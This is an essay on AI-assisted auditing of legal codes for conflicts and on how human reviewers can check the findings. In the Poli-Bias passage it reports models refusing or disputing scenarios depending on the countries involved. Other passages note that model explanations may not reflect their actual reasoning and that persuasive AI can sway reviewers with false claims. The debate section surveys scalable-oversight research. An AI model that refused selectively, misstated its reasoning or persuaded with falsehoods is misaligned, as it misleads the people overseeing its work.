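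In 2004, the audit could have shown at most that the two clauses conflict under one reading of EU law. Article 344 is a promise between member states, and many lawyers thought it did not cover disputes between a state and a private investor. The arbitrators rejected Slovakia's argument that joining the EU had ended the investment treaty or overridden its arbitration clause. The German court saw no conflict when it referred the case, and neither did the EU court's own Advocate General, who advises the judges.

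Such a report would have been most useful early on, before the problem was already known. By September 2016 the European Commission was formally asking Slovakia, the Netherlands and three other countries to terminate their investment treaties with other EU members.

Even after the 2018 ruling, many arbitration tribunals continued to accept claims by EU investors against EU states. In 2020, most member states signed an agreement to terminate the investment treaties between them. Zapatero treats clashes between the decisions of different treaty bodies as a separate kind of treaty conflict. An audit would need the decisions as well as the treaties to find these clashes.

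### Software for comparing treaties

Researchers have been comparing treaty texts by computer for about a decade. In *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (2016), Alschner and Skougarevskiy measured similarities in wording among more than 2,000 investment treaties. Other researchers have compared trade agreements similarly. This work helps show which countries reuse their own drafts and which accept other countries' terms, and the same methods could find copies of a problematic clause. But they don't test for conflict, and they would probably have missed the one in Achmea, because article 8 and the EU rule on disputes share very little wording.

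Published tests of systems that detect conflicts between treaties are hard to find and may not exist. Tests on statutes and contracts are a weak guide to how well such a system would perform, because they did not require a model to work out which states each rule binds.

Measuring a system's precision and recall requires confirmed conflicts, which are probably harder to find than the texts of the treaties. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. The Italian researchers could take confirmed conflicts from the rulings of a constitutional court, but courts seldom declare that two treaties conflict. Zapatero finds formal treaty conflicts remarkably rare, despite the thousands of treaties in force, and describes a strong presumption that treaties do not conflict. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law,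 reports few case studies of such conflicts and no comparative analyses. It attributes this partly to the same presumption, which leads lawyers to define conflict very narrowly.

Language models may also treat countries differently. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models' analyses of international conflicts change with the countries involved, using scenarios about violations such as aggression, war crimes and breaches of maritime law. Some models answered normally about one country but refused to answer, or disputed the scenario itself, when it involved the other, and this explained much of the difference in their results. The scenarios didn't concern conflicts between treaties, but a treaty audit could have the same problem. If the software recorded a refusal as "no conflict", nobody would notice. An auditor could check by repeating each question with the countries' names swapped, or with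 "State A" and "State B" in their place.

Researchers could test a system on old disputes. For Achmea, they could supply the treaties in force in May 2004 and see whether the system flags article 8. Current models were almost certainly trained on commentary about Achmea, though, so a model might recognise the case instead of finding the conflict. A fairer test would use disputes that arose after the model's training ended.

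## What a conflict report must contain to be checkable

A conflict report is the document a reviewer receives for each alleged conflict found in an audit. A finding from Germany is a useful model because a reader can check most of it by reading a few short texts.

German statutes often leave details to government regulations. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the executive adopts these regulations on the basis of statutory authorisation. Article 80(1) of the German constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it.

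In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for regulations that break this rule. They report a substantial number of faults in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. One of their three examples concerns a council of doctors.

### A missing letter

The council advises Germany's labour ministry on which illnesses to recognise as occupational diseases. In July 2026 the government added an illness to the official list, Parkinson's syndrome caused by years of applying pesticides. The same amendment made the council's papers confidential, and Ringe and Folkerts argue that this second change may be void. Their argument has four steps:

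1. Since August 1, 2026, section 9(5) of the Occupational Diseases Regulation has made the council's "advisory materials" confidential, apart from its recommendations, opinions and closing reports.
2. As its authority for the amendment, the government cited the first two sentences of section 9(1) in Book VII of the Social Code.
3. Those two sentences let the government designate diseases as occupational. They don't mention the council.
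4. The power to regulate the council's "status and organization" is in the next subsection, (1a), which the government didn't cite.

If a provision is void whenever the cited authority doesn't cover it, as Ringe and Folkerts maintain, the confidentiality rule is void.

A reader can check the second step against a separate document. The Bundesrat's *Siebte Verordnung zur Änderung der Berufskrankheiten-Verordnung* (2026) is the draft that the government sent to the chamber representing the German states. It has the same citation in both the opening formula and the explanation of the government's power to act, so the citation can't be a slip made in copying the final text. The explanation also attributes the council's advisory role to section 9, subsection 1, "letter 1", which doesn't exist. The drafters presumably meant (1a).

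The third and fourth steps depend on the date. Parliament amended Book VII in April 2026, so the reader needs section 9 as it stood in July. The legal publisher Haufe has the German text from before that amendment, and the sentence on the council in that text matches the July version that Ringe and Folkerts translate. Using the older text therefore causes no error here, but it could with another provision.

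### What the texts leave open

The government's best defence is that subsection (1a) requires it to regulate the council "in the regulation under subsection 1", so it could argue that citing subsection 1 identified the right regulation. According to a summary in HRR-Strafrecht, an online law journal, the citation rule is meant, among other things, to make the statutory authority recognisable and therefore easy to find. Anyone who looks up subsection 1 will see (1a) directly below it. But the government cited only two sentences of subsection 1, both about diseases, and a reader would not guess from them that it was also using a power over the council. Ringe and Folkerts seem to have the better argument, though a court could disagree.

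It is also unclear whether the confidentiality of papers is part of a council's "organization". If it is, the government needed to cite (1a). If it isn't, (1a) doesn't authorise the rule, and the government needs another power. In either case, the rule would be valid only if a court held that the power to list diseases includes a power to protect the advice behind the list.

German courts sometimes reject such challenges. In a case about overlong trucks, Germany's constitutional court rejected a challenge to a regulation, and the citation rule was one of the provisions at issue (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2014). A successful challenge does not always take effect at once. The same court found that a rule on keeping hens breached the constitution's article on animal protection, but it left the rule in force until March 31, 2012 (Federal Constitutional Court, 2010).

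Even if the new confidentiality rule is void, the council's papers don't all become public. The Bundesrat draft explains that the regulation already required confidentiality for papers the council produced itself. A void amendment would not replace the older rule, so the older rule presumably still applies, provided the government cited the right authority when making it. The government would lose the extension to submissions and letters from outsiders, which the old wording did not clearly cover.

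*Aktuelles zu Berufskrankheiten* (Harth, 2025) reproduces an earlier text of the regulation, which also requires the council's members themselves to keep the deliberations secret even after they leave.

Replies from German lawyers or officials are hard to find. The accident insurers' association (DGUV) had welcomed the clarification in June 2026, four months before the finding came out, and raised no question about authority in its summary in *Bedarf konkreter Formulierung von Einwirkungen und Krankheitsbildern* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier responded in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), calling such work "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming", but this comment does not address the German constitution.

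Ringe and Folkerts write in their introduction that they have identified void provisions, but in their summary of this example they write only that the rule "may be void". The summary is right, because whether the omission of (1a) makes the rule void is a legal judgment, although anyone can confirm that the government didn't cite it.

### The parts of a report

The four steps are easy to check because each depends on words a reader can look up. A conflict report should therefore begin with exact quotations from both provisions, links to the official texts, and the date each came into force. It should also quote any definitions the finding relies on, since these are often in another section or act.

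The report must next give a witness case, which a person or a solver can supply, and the result under each norm. For the German finding, suppose a journalist asks the ministry on September 1, 2026 for a letter that a pesticide maker sent to the council. If the new rule is valid, the letter is confidential. If it is void, the ministry has to rely on the older sentence, which may not cover letters from outsiders, or on some other law. A reviewer who sees this case is unlikely to conclude that the finding makes all the council's papers public.

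The report should then record everything that might resolve the conflict, including the priority rules the auditor tried, the reading assumed for each disputed word, such as "organization", and any court decision or other regulation that may have settled the matter. Finally, it should state what would refute the finding. In the German case, a court could refute it by ruling that citing one subsection also covers the next. An official correction adding (1a) to the citation would also refute it, if German law allows the government to correct the citation afterwards.

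### A locked door

Suppose two ministries have each made a regulation that applies to homes for people with dementia. One wants to stop residents from wandering out at night, and the other wants everyone to be able to escape from a fire. An audit dated October 1, 2026 might produce this report, shown with the ways a reviewer could discover a fault in each part:

| Part | Entry | How a fault would come to light |
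|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Dementia Care Regulation, section 6, in force since January 1, 2016: "The operator shall keep every outside door of a dementia unit locked from 10 pm to 6 am." Fire Exits Regulation, section 14, in force since July 1, 2021: "The operator of a care home shall ensure that anyone inside can open every exit door at all times without a key or code." | Software compares the quotations and dates with the official texts. |
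| Definitions | A door is "locked" if opening it takes a key or code (Dementia Care, section 2). A "care home" includes a dementia unit, and an "exit door" is any door on an escape route (Fire Exits, section 3). | The reviewer reads both sections and checks that the definitions apply to these rules. |
| Witness case | At 11 pm on March 3, 2026, a dementia unit has 12 residents and one outside door, which is on the escape route. | The reviewer checks the facts against every condition in both rules. |
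| Results | Section 6: opening the door must take a key or code. Section 14: it must take neither. | The reviewer looks for a way to comply with both. |
| Priority rules | The regulations have equal rank. Section 14 is later. Section 6 is arguably more specific, but each rule covers doors that the other doesn't. Unresolved. | The reviewer checks the rank and dates, and looks for a clause that puts one regulation first. |
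| Reading assumed | "At all times" includes nights when there is no fire. | Another lawyer reads the phrase differently. |
| Possible settlements | A search of court decisions, amendments and ministry guidance for both section numbers found nothing relevant. | The reviewer searches by subject instead of section number. |
| What would refute it | An exemption for doors that unlock when the fire alarm sounds, or a court decision that such doors satisfy section 14. | The reviewer thinks of an obvious answer that is not on the list. |

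Mistakes in the first five rows are fairly easy to catch. If the auditor had set the witness case at 7 am, a reviewer comparing that time with section 6 would see that the section doesn't apply. A reviewer might also suggest a way to comply with both rules, such as having a night nurse carry the key, but that fails because anyone inside has to be able to open the door. Adding a second exit wouldn't help either, since section 6 requires the operator to lock every outside door.

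The reading is harder to judge. If "at all times" means "whenever people need to escape", the operator can comply with both sections by installing a lock that releases when the alarm sounds. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about this. The report can't settle the question, but it shows the reviewer which three words are in dispute.

Reviewers are most likely to miss errors in the search for settlements. Suppose the fire service issued a circular in 2022 accepting alarm-controlled locks in "facilities for confused residents". The circular mentions neither section number, so the auditor's search missed it, and a reviewer who repeated that search would miss it too. The report should therefore list the sources and search terms. Even then, the reviewer has to take more on trust for this row than for any other.

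### The model's own explanation

The model's own explanation of why the provisions conflict would be simpler to give the reviewer, but it may not describe what led to the finding, because a language model generates an explanation in much the same way as it generates an answer. A model might flag the two door rules because its training data included news stories about fires in care homes, then explain the finding entirely by the wording of the sections, and the reviewer would have no way to tell.

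Whether the two door rules conflict does not depend on why the model picked them out, so a reader can check the conflict without knowing the model's reasoning. A model could also explain its reasoning completely and accurately while relying on a version of section 6 that the ministry repealed last year. Herrmann and Breitinger (2026), in *KI in der Rechtsprüfung*, likewise argue that explainable AI (methods for showing how a system arrived at its output) is not enough by itself for legal review.

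Omissions are also harder to see in an explanation than in a form. If a well-written paragraph about the doors left out the priority rules, a busy reviewer might not notice, whereas an empty row in the form is obvious. This matters because the small models that Italiani and colleagues tested often dropped the conditions attached to a rule.

In a large audit, a model will probably also fill in most of the form, and it can make mistakes there too. But the reviewer can check the entries, because they refer to things outside the model, such as an official text, a date or a court decision. The model's explanation may still help the people who run the audit, for instance by showing that the model keeps confusing two definitions.

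### Which conflicts are easiest to check

A report of this kind helps most with missing authority, at least in a country with a citation rule like Germany's. With most conflicts, a provision nobody has looked at could resolve the problem. But if a regulation must cite its own authority, an uncited provision can't supply it, so the reviewer only has to read the cited provisions. Without a citation rule, the reviewer would have to search every statute for a source of the power, and missing authority would probably be harder to check than incompatible duties. The same is true when the cited power is very broad, such as a power to take "necessary measures".

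Conflicting numbers or dates come next. If one rule sets a filing deadline of March 31 and another sets April 30 for the same form, the reviewer needs little more than the two texts to confirm the conflict. The main risk is that the numbers are compatible, for example because both are minimums.

Incompatible duties are somewhat harder to check, because the reviewer has to be sure that no action would satisfy both. This often depends on facts outside the law. For example, a lawyer who has never heard of alarm-controlled locks might accept the door conflict without considering whether such locks would resolve it.

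When rules set vague standards, a report can establish a conflict only under assumptions about what those standards require. Suppose one rule requires a workshop to be "adequately ventilated" and another requires it to be "reasonably warm". In a cold week the owner may be unable to meet both. If the report assumes that "reasonably warm" means at least 18°C and "adequately ventilated" means keeping two windows open, a reviewer can check for a conflict by measuring the temperature with the windows open. The measurement won't show that the law requires 18°C or two open windows, and another reviewer could choose different figures and find no conflict.

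The last kind of conflict is between the purposes of two policies. Suppose an audit reports that a government contradicts itself by subsidising tobacco farmers while taxing cigarettes to discourage smoking. The report can list the reasons its author considered for having both policies, and a reviewer can refute the claim by offering another good reason, such as protecting farm jobs as smoking declines. But a reviewer who can't think of one hasn't confirmed the clash, because someone else might.

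## How well people catch wrong findings, and when review becomes trust

A conflict report gives reviewers what they need to reject a wrong finding, but they still have to use it. Experiments on people checking AI-reported conflicts between laws are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from law students who checked an AI system's advice on court files.

### Law students and debt cases

US courts can order people who don't respond to a debt lawsuit to pay without a trial. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check each request for such a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewed 92 requests and found six with a defect that should have prevented judgment. The court had reviewed them without AI and rejected none.

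The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 files against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per file. Some students, chosen at random, also saw advice from an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, a short explanation, and quotations that software had located in the file.

The students with the assistant got about 94% of their decisions right, compared with 88% for the others, and took a quarter less time. The assistant's advice was right about 93% of the time.

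Unlike most trials of AI in legal work, this one measured whether people catch the AI's mistakes. The students corrected most of them, but accepted some that students without the assistant would have avoided. They must also have rejected a fair amount of good advice, because their error rate was about 6%. If they had only corrected mistakes, it would have fallen from the assistant's 7% to below 4%. Reviewers who treated an AI audit's findings the same way would remove most of the false conflicts, but also some of the real ones.

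The next table shows how many of the defects in the files each group found.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is proven and recent enough | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request doesn't exceed the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance is proven | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Every sale of the debt is proven | 6 | 50% | 50% |

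Overall, the unaided students missed about a quarter of the defects and the assisted students about a sixth. The assistant saved the most time when students had to search many pages for one fact, which they could check quickly once the assistant pointed them to the page. It helped less with tracing a debt through several buyers, which takes more reasoning, but six defects are too few to conclude much from.

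An audit would be a harder test, because the assistant was nearly always right, whereas only 15% of the contradictions that models reported in the privacy-policy study were real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms might become more sceptical or just get tired.

### Trials that graded the finished work

Other recent trials show that AI improves legal work, but they don't count the mistakes people caught. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had people, mostly law students, solve 15 exam-style cases with a two-hour limit for each. Participants could always use statutes and legal databases, and for randomly chosen cases they could also use any language model.

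An AI grader gave the 65 unaided solutions an average of 50.0 points out of 100 and the 155 AI-assisted ones 65.7. When human graders marked a smaller set without knowing who had written what, the gap was about 14 points. But the three best models scored between 67 and 69 on their own, so people using AI did no better on average than those models. The researchers collected only the final solutions, so a participant who checked every line could have received the same score as one who copied the model's answer.

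Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 law students summarised a rule from several sources. Those who used AI did 50% to 70% better. They also did better on a later task without it, so the AI had not stopped them from learning the material. At the end, everyone used AI to revise a memo, and some of the stronger memos got worse. That is indirect evidence of over-reliance, since those students had accepted changes that they would have done better to reject. They had only 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

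In the 2025 trial *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students produced better work with either of two AI tools, one of which searched legal sources. The earlier *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Reviewers of an audit would probably also gain more from highlighted passages in two provisions reported to conflict than from a summary of them.

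### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An audit that lets reviewers approve a finding with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would encourage the same behaviour.

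Experts can also be misled by AI errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them it came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they were told it came from an AI rather than a person. The wrong score was the same in both cases, so the difference was due to the label.

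The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. This is encouraging for a tax ministry whose lawyers check findings about tax, but less so for an audit of a whole legal code, where the same lawyers might have to check findings about fisheries.

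Warnings and rewards help somewhat. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports an experiment in which immediate feedback and cash for correct answers reduced people's deference to faulty AI but did not end it. In another experiment, researchers warned students that ChatGPT is unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.

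Telling people how accurate the system is may work better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who relied on a poor AI adviser became worse at detecting lies than they were on their own, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. An auditor should therefore tell reviewers what share of earlier findings turned out to be wrong, preferably for each kind of conflict.

### Invented citations

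Citations to court cases that don't exist are among the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone can look up the case. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such citations, and by November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

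In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, some involving nonexistent statutes (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, and that moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

The number of new court cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The cases show that some lawyers skip a check that takes a minute, even though a court may punish them for it. We can't tell from these counts how often that happens, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors the courts missed.

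As fabrications become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be hard to spot. Software can detect a case that doesn't exist, but Hicks notes that someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that commercial legal AI tools often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" claimed for them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's subcommittee on AI, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

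Conflict reports can fail in the same way. The paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim needs an authority that exists, applies, is current, has the status claimed for it and supports the point. A report on the invoice rules could quote both provisions accurately and still be wrong because a definition exempts small businesses, and a reviewer who checked only the quotations would approve it.

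People may learn to check AI output from bad experiences with it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, and those who never had rated theirs at 2.8. But students who check more also find more invented citations, so the survey can't establish which came first.

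### A model that argues for its own finding

When reviewers question the model about a finding, its replies could persuade them even if the replies are wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a person trying to change their minds. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to a charity.

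The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When it wrote freely, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

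Suppose a reviewer doubts that the two regulations on care-home doors conflict, because the doors could unlock when the fire alarm sounds. The model might reply with ten points about the history of fire regulation, the meaning of "at all times" and the habits of building inspectors. The reviewer has 15 minutes for the finding and can't check all ten. If the research applies here, the reviewer will find the number of points persuasive even if several are false.

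This result may apply only partly to a legal audit. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, and they didn't have the decisive documents in front of them, whereas a lawyer can open both regulations. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade. An audit wouldn't normally do that, but asking a model to explain why two provisions conflict comes close to it. A sensible audit would limit the model to short entries that each cite a source, and have reviewers write down their own view before they see the model's argument.

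### The argument that nobody can supervise a large audit

Critics can combine these problems into a general objection:

1. A large audit produces more findings than people can review properly.
2. The hard findings depend on interpretation, so reviewers can't settle them by looking something up.
3. Reviewers who have little time and nothing to look up will rely on the system's own account.
4. Other people will then act on the findings as if a lawyer had checked them.

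The critic concludes that the audit amounts to legal advice without supervision.

The volume of reports is a burden when an audit passes on everything it flags. In the earlier example of ten million pairs, reviewing every report would take about 25,000 hours. Even a few claims can take a long time to check. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, quotes a news report that the European Parliament's legal service has at times spent days investigating claims that members made with AI.

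But an auditor doesn't have to review every finding. If lawyers have properly checked 50 findings, those 50 are just as reliable when another 100,000 are unread, as long as nobody presents the unread ones as checked. The main danger is pressure to clear the backlog, which the Los Angeles court attorneys faced without any AI.

Some findings depend on interpretation much more than others. Readers can check for themselves that a German regulation doesn't cite a particular subsection. At the other extreme, the human graders in BenGER differed by an average of 24 points out of 100 on the same solution. If experts disagree that much, one reviewer's approval of a hard finding is weak evidence that it is right. The reviewer can still confirm that the finding depends on a particular reading of "at all times", and report it as arguable.

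The evidence on reliance is mixed. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they had ten minutes per file, a checklist and exact quotations. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people do worse when correcting a mistake takes effort or the subject is unfamiliar. Unaided judgment is also flawed. *Man and machine* (2026) lists studies that found hindsight bias, anchoring and other errors in judges. Reliance on the system is therefore a serious risk when review is badly organised, but the experiments don't show that it is inevitable.

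Whether the result is legal advice depends on who uses it and how. A ministry lawyer who treats a finding as a lead and then reads the statutes is supervising the system. But a shopkeeper who relies on an audit to decide that she may delete her invoices is getting legal advice, even if the audit carries a disclaimer.

Senior lawyers often approve a junior's work without redoing it, but they usually know what kinds of mistakes juniors make. That knowledge is largely missing for AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted work carefully, while research barely describes how often these tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are, or how easily people can spot them. New York's court rules refer to error rates that nobody has measured.

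The objection therefore applies to an audit that gives the public thousands of unreviewed findings about vague standards, but not to a short list of findings that a lawyer has checked against the texts. Most real audits would fall somewhere between the two and would have to show how thoroughly each finding had been checked.

### When an audit finds nothing

The objection is much stronger against a claim that a body of law contains no conflicts. A reviewer can confirm that the invoice rules conflict by looking at one four-year-old invoice, but no single case can confirm that the code has no conflicts, because that claim covers every combination of provisions, every set of facts and every reasonable reading.

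Reviewers also never see the conflicts that an audit misses. Such a conflict may come to light only when, for example, a privacy regulator fines a business for keeping invoices that its tax adviser told it to keep. The business may have relied on the audit because it reported no problem.

Even a solver's proof covers only the formulas. Without a proof, an auditor can honestly report only that a particular search of particular texts, on a given date, found no conflicts. An estimate of how many conflicts the search missed makes the report more useful, but it doesn't show that the texts are free of conflicts.

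### Checking a random sample

If reviewers can't check every finding, they can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Suppose an audit reports 2,000 conflicts and a lawyer checks 150 of them. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 38 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 2,000.

If a share *q* of the findings is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is about (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a sample of 150, that chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 2%. A lawyer who finds no errors in the sample can say with 95% confidence that at most 2% of all the findings are wrong. When a sample has no errors, 3 ÷ *n* gives nearly the same upper limit.

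| Wrong findings in the sample of 150 | Upper limit for the whole audit | Wrong findings among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | up to 40 |
| 3 | 5.1% | up to about 100 |
| 6 | 7.7% | up to about 155 |

This calculation assumes that the lawyer recognises every wrong finding. If the lawyer catches only 60% of them, a sample with no apparent errors gives an upper limit of 3.3%, or about 65 wrong findings. An auditor can estimate the catch rate by secretly mixing in findings known to be false. If the lawyer rejects 30 of 50 such findings, the catch rate is about 60%, though invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

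The sample should also be large enough to judge different kinds of conflict separately. An audit could be right about every clash of dates and wrong about half the clashes of vague standards, and the average wouldn't show the difference. Even a good average doesn't establish that a particular finding is right, so someone still has to check the one about locked doors before the owner of a care home acts on it.

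Sampling is far less useful for finding missed conflicts, because they are so rare. Suppose a lawyer spends 750 hours checking 3,000 random pairs out of ten million that the audit cleared, and finds no conflicts. Up to one pair in 1,000 could still conflict, which would be 10,000 missed conflicts. To show that the audit missed fewer than 100, the lawyer would have to check about 300,000 pairs, which would take 75,000 hours.

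### Two models on opposite sides

Another remedy is to have one model argue that two provisions conflict and a second argue that they don't, while a person judges between them. AI safety researchers call this debate, and they have tested it mainly on questions with known answers.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue before a judge who had not read the passage in question. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, so persuasive AI seems less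 dangerous when it has an opponent.

The benefit of debate is less certain when the judge can read everything the debaters can. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate consistently beat a single adviser, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

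A legal reviewer has both provisions but not the rest of the code. An opposing model would probably help most by finding something the reviewer hasn't seen, such as a fire service circular that permits alarm-controlled locks. Software could confirm that the circular exists, and the reviewer could read it. But if neither model finds the circular, the reviewer won't learn of it from the debate. Debate would also help less with the meaning of "at all times", which may have no right answer.

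### Second audits

People already check AI legal advice by asking several models the same question. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about such advice, found that about a tenth described doing this. But different models make many of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

AI reviewers may also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared AI graders with the human committee for a Polish legal exam, and every AI grader gave higher marks than the committee. In BenGER, the main AI grader was about as close to the human graders as they were to one another when grading solutions written by people, but not when grading solutions written by AI. This result is rough because only five human graders took part, but it is relevant to a second AI audit, which would consist largely of judging AI-written text.

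Disagreement between models can be more informative. Charlotin asked several models which French court would review a budget that the government adopted by ordinance, a question on which lawyers are divided. The models mostly cited the same two blog posts, but some gave confident answers and others described the question as open. An auditor who saw only a confident answer would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

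A second audit is most useful when different people do it using a different method. A lawyer could read the two provisions without seeing the first audit's verdict and decide whether they conflict. This takes longer than reading a finished report, so it makes sense mainly for a random sample and for findings where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### A name on every finding

The last remedy is to publish a finding only after a named lawyer has taken responsibility for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Naming the lawyer also gives anyone harmed by a wrong finding someone to complain to.

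But lawyers already sign court filings, and hundreds have still cited cases that don't exist. A signature would mean more if the lawyer also had to record which definitions they read, what ways of complying with both rules they considered, and how long the review took. The auditor should also publish the number of findings each person signed. At 15 minutes per finding, a lawyer can check about 30 in a working day, so a lawyer who signs 300 in a day has not checked them all.

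## How governments and others use the findings

Suppose a lawyer has confirmed that the two regulations on care-home doors conflict. The fire ministry can then exempt locks that release when the alarm sounds, or parliament can pass a law that settles the question. A court can settle it too, but only if someone brings a case. Until the conflict is resolved, an operator facing a fine for locked doors can cite the dementia rule in its defence. An inspector can also penalise any operator with a door covered by both regulations, because the operator must break one of them.

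Lawyers and judges used lists of legal provisions long before AI could compile them. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex, using 59 key words. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) says the result became a blueprint for equal-rights lawsuits. It also mentions a Supreme Court case in which Justice Stephen Breyer, in his dissent, listed 573 agency arrangements that the ruling might affect.

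Governments have begun to use AI systems to produce such lists. San Francisco and Virginia have published enough detail to show what happened after they received theirs.

### San Francisco's unread reports

San Francisco's laws require its departments to write many reports. The City Attorney's Office wanted a full list, so researchers at Stanford ran STARA, their statutory search tool, on the municipal code and the resolutions of the city's Board of Supervisors. It found 528 required reports in about 16 million words. City Attorney David Chiu said the code is so long that his office would probably never have attempted the project without STARA.

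The office then asked city departments which reports were obsolete, could be simpler or no longer served a purpose. By June 2025 this had led to a 351-page proposal to delete or merge 36% of the reports that the city could amend, or at most about 190 of the 528. One was a report every two years on newspaper racks, which have nearly disappeared from the streets. Another, required for 80 years, was a quarterly report on the Redevelopment Agency, which already reports elsewhere. The proposal would also combine several overlapping housing reports into one.

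STARA found the reporting duties, but the departments had to judge whether those duties were still useful, because the legal code doesn't show whether anyone reads the reports. The departments had a stake in the answer because they have to write the reports, and people who use them might have answered differently.

Surani and colleagues give no error rate for the list of 528. If STARA was as precise here as in its earlier tests, perhaps 10 to 30 entries were wrong. The consultation would probably have exposed most of these errors, because a department would notice if the list included a report it had never been required to write.

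The city's code may contain contradictions, although the search wasn't looking for them. One provision requires anyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen, which probably violates a federal law against discrimination. A lawyer can check this by comparing the two. Another provision requires people under 21 to have a parent's or guardian's consent to get a library card. That rule seems merely old-fashioned, and the city has to decide whether it still wants it.

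### Virginia's target

On July 11, 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations. According to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), an AI tool would scan every regulation and guidance document to flag contradictions between regulations and statutes, identify redundancies and suggest simpler wording.

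Virginia hired a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, for three months at $150,000, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state* (2025). Vulcan's software collects the state's regulations along with state and federal law, splits them into separate provisions, looks for possible changes and drafts new text. Agency staff decide what to do with the suggestions, and Virginia law requires public notice and a chance to comment when an agency changes a regulation.

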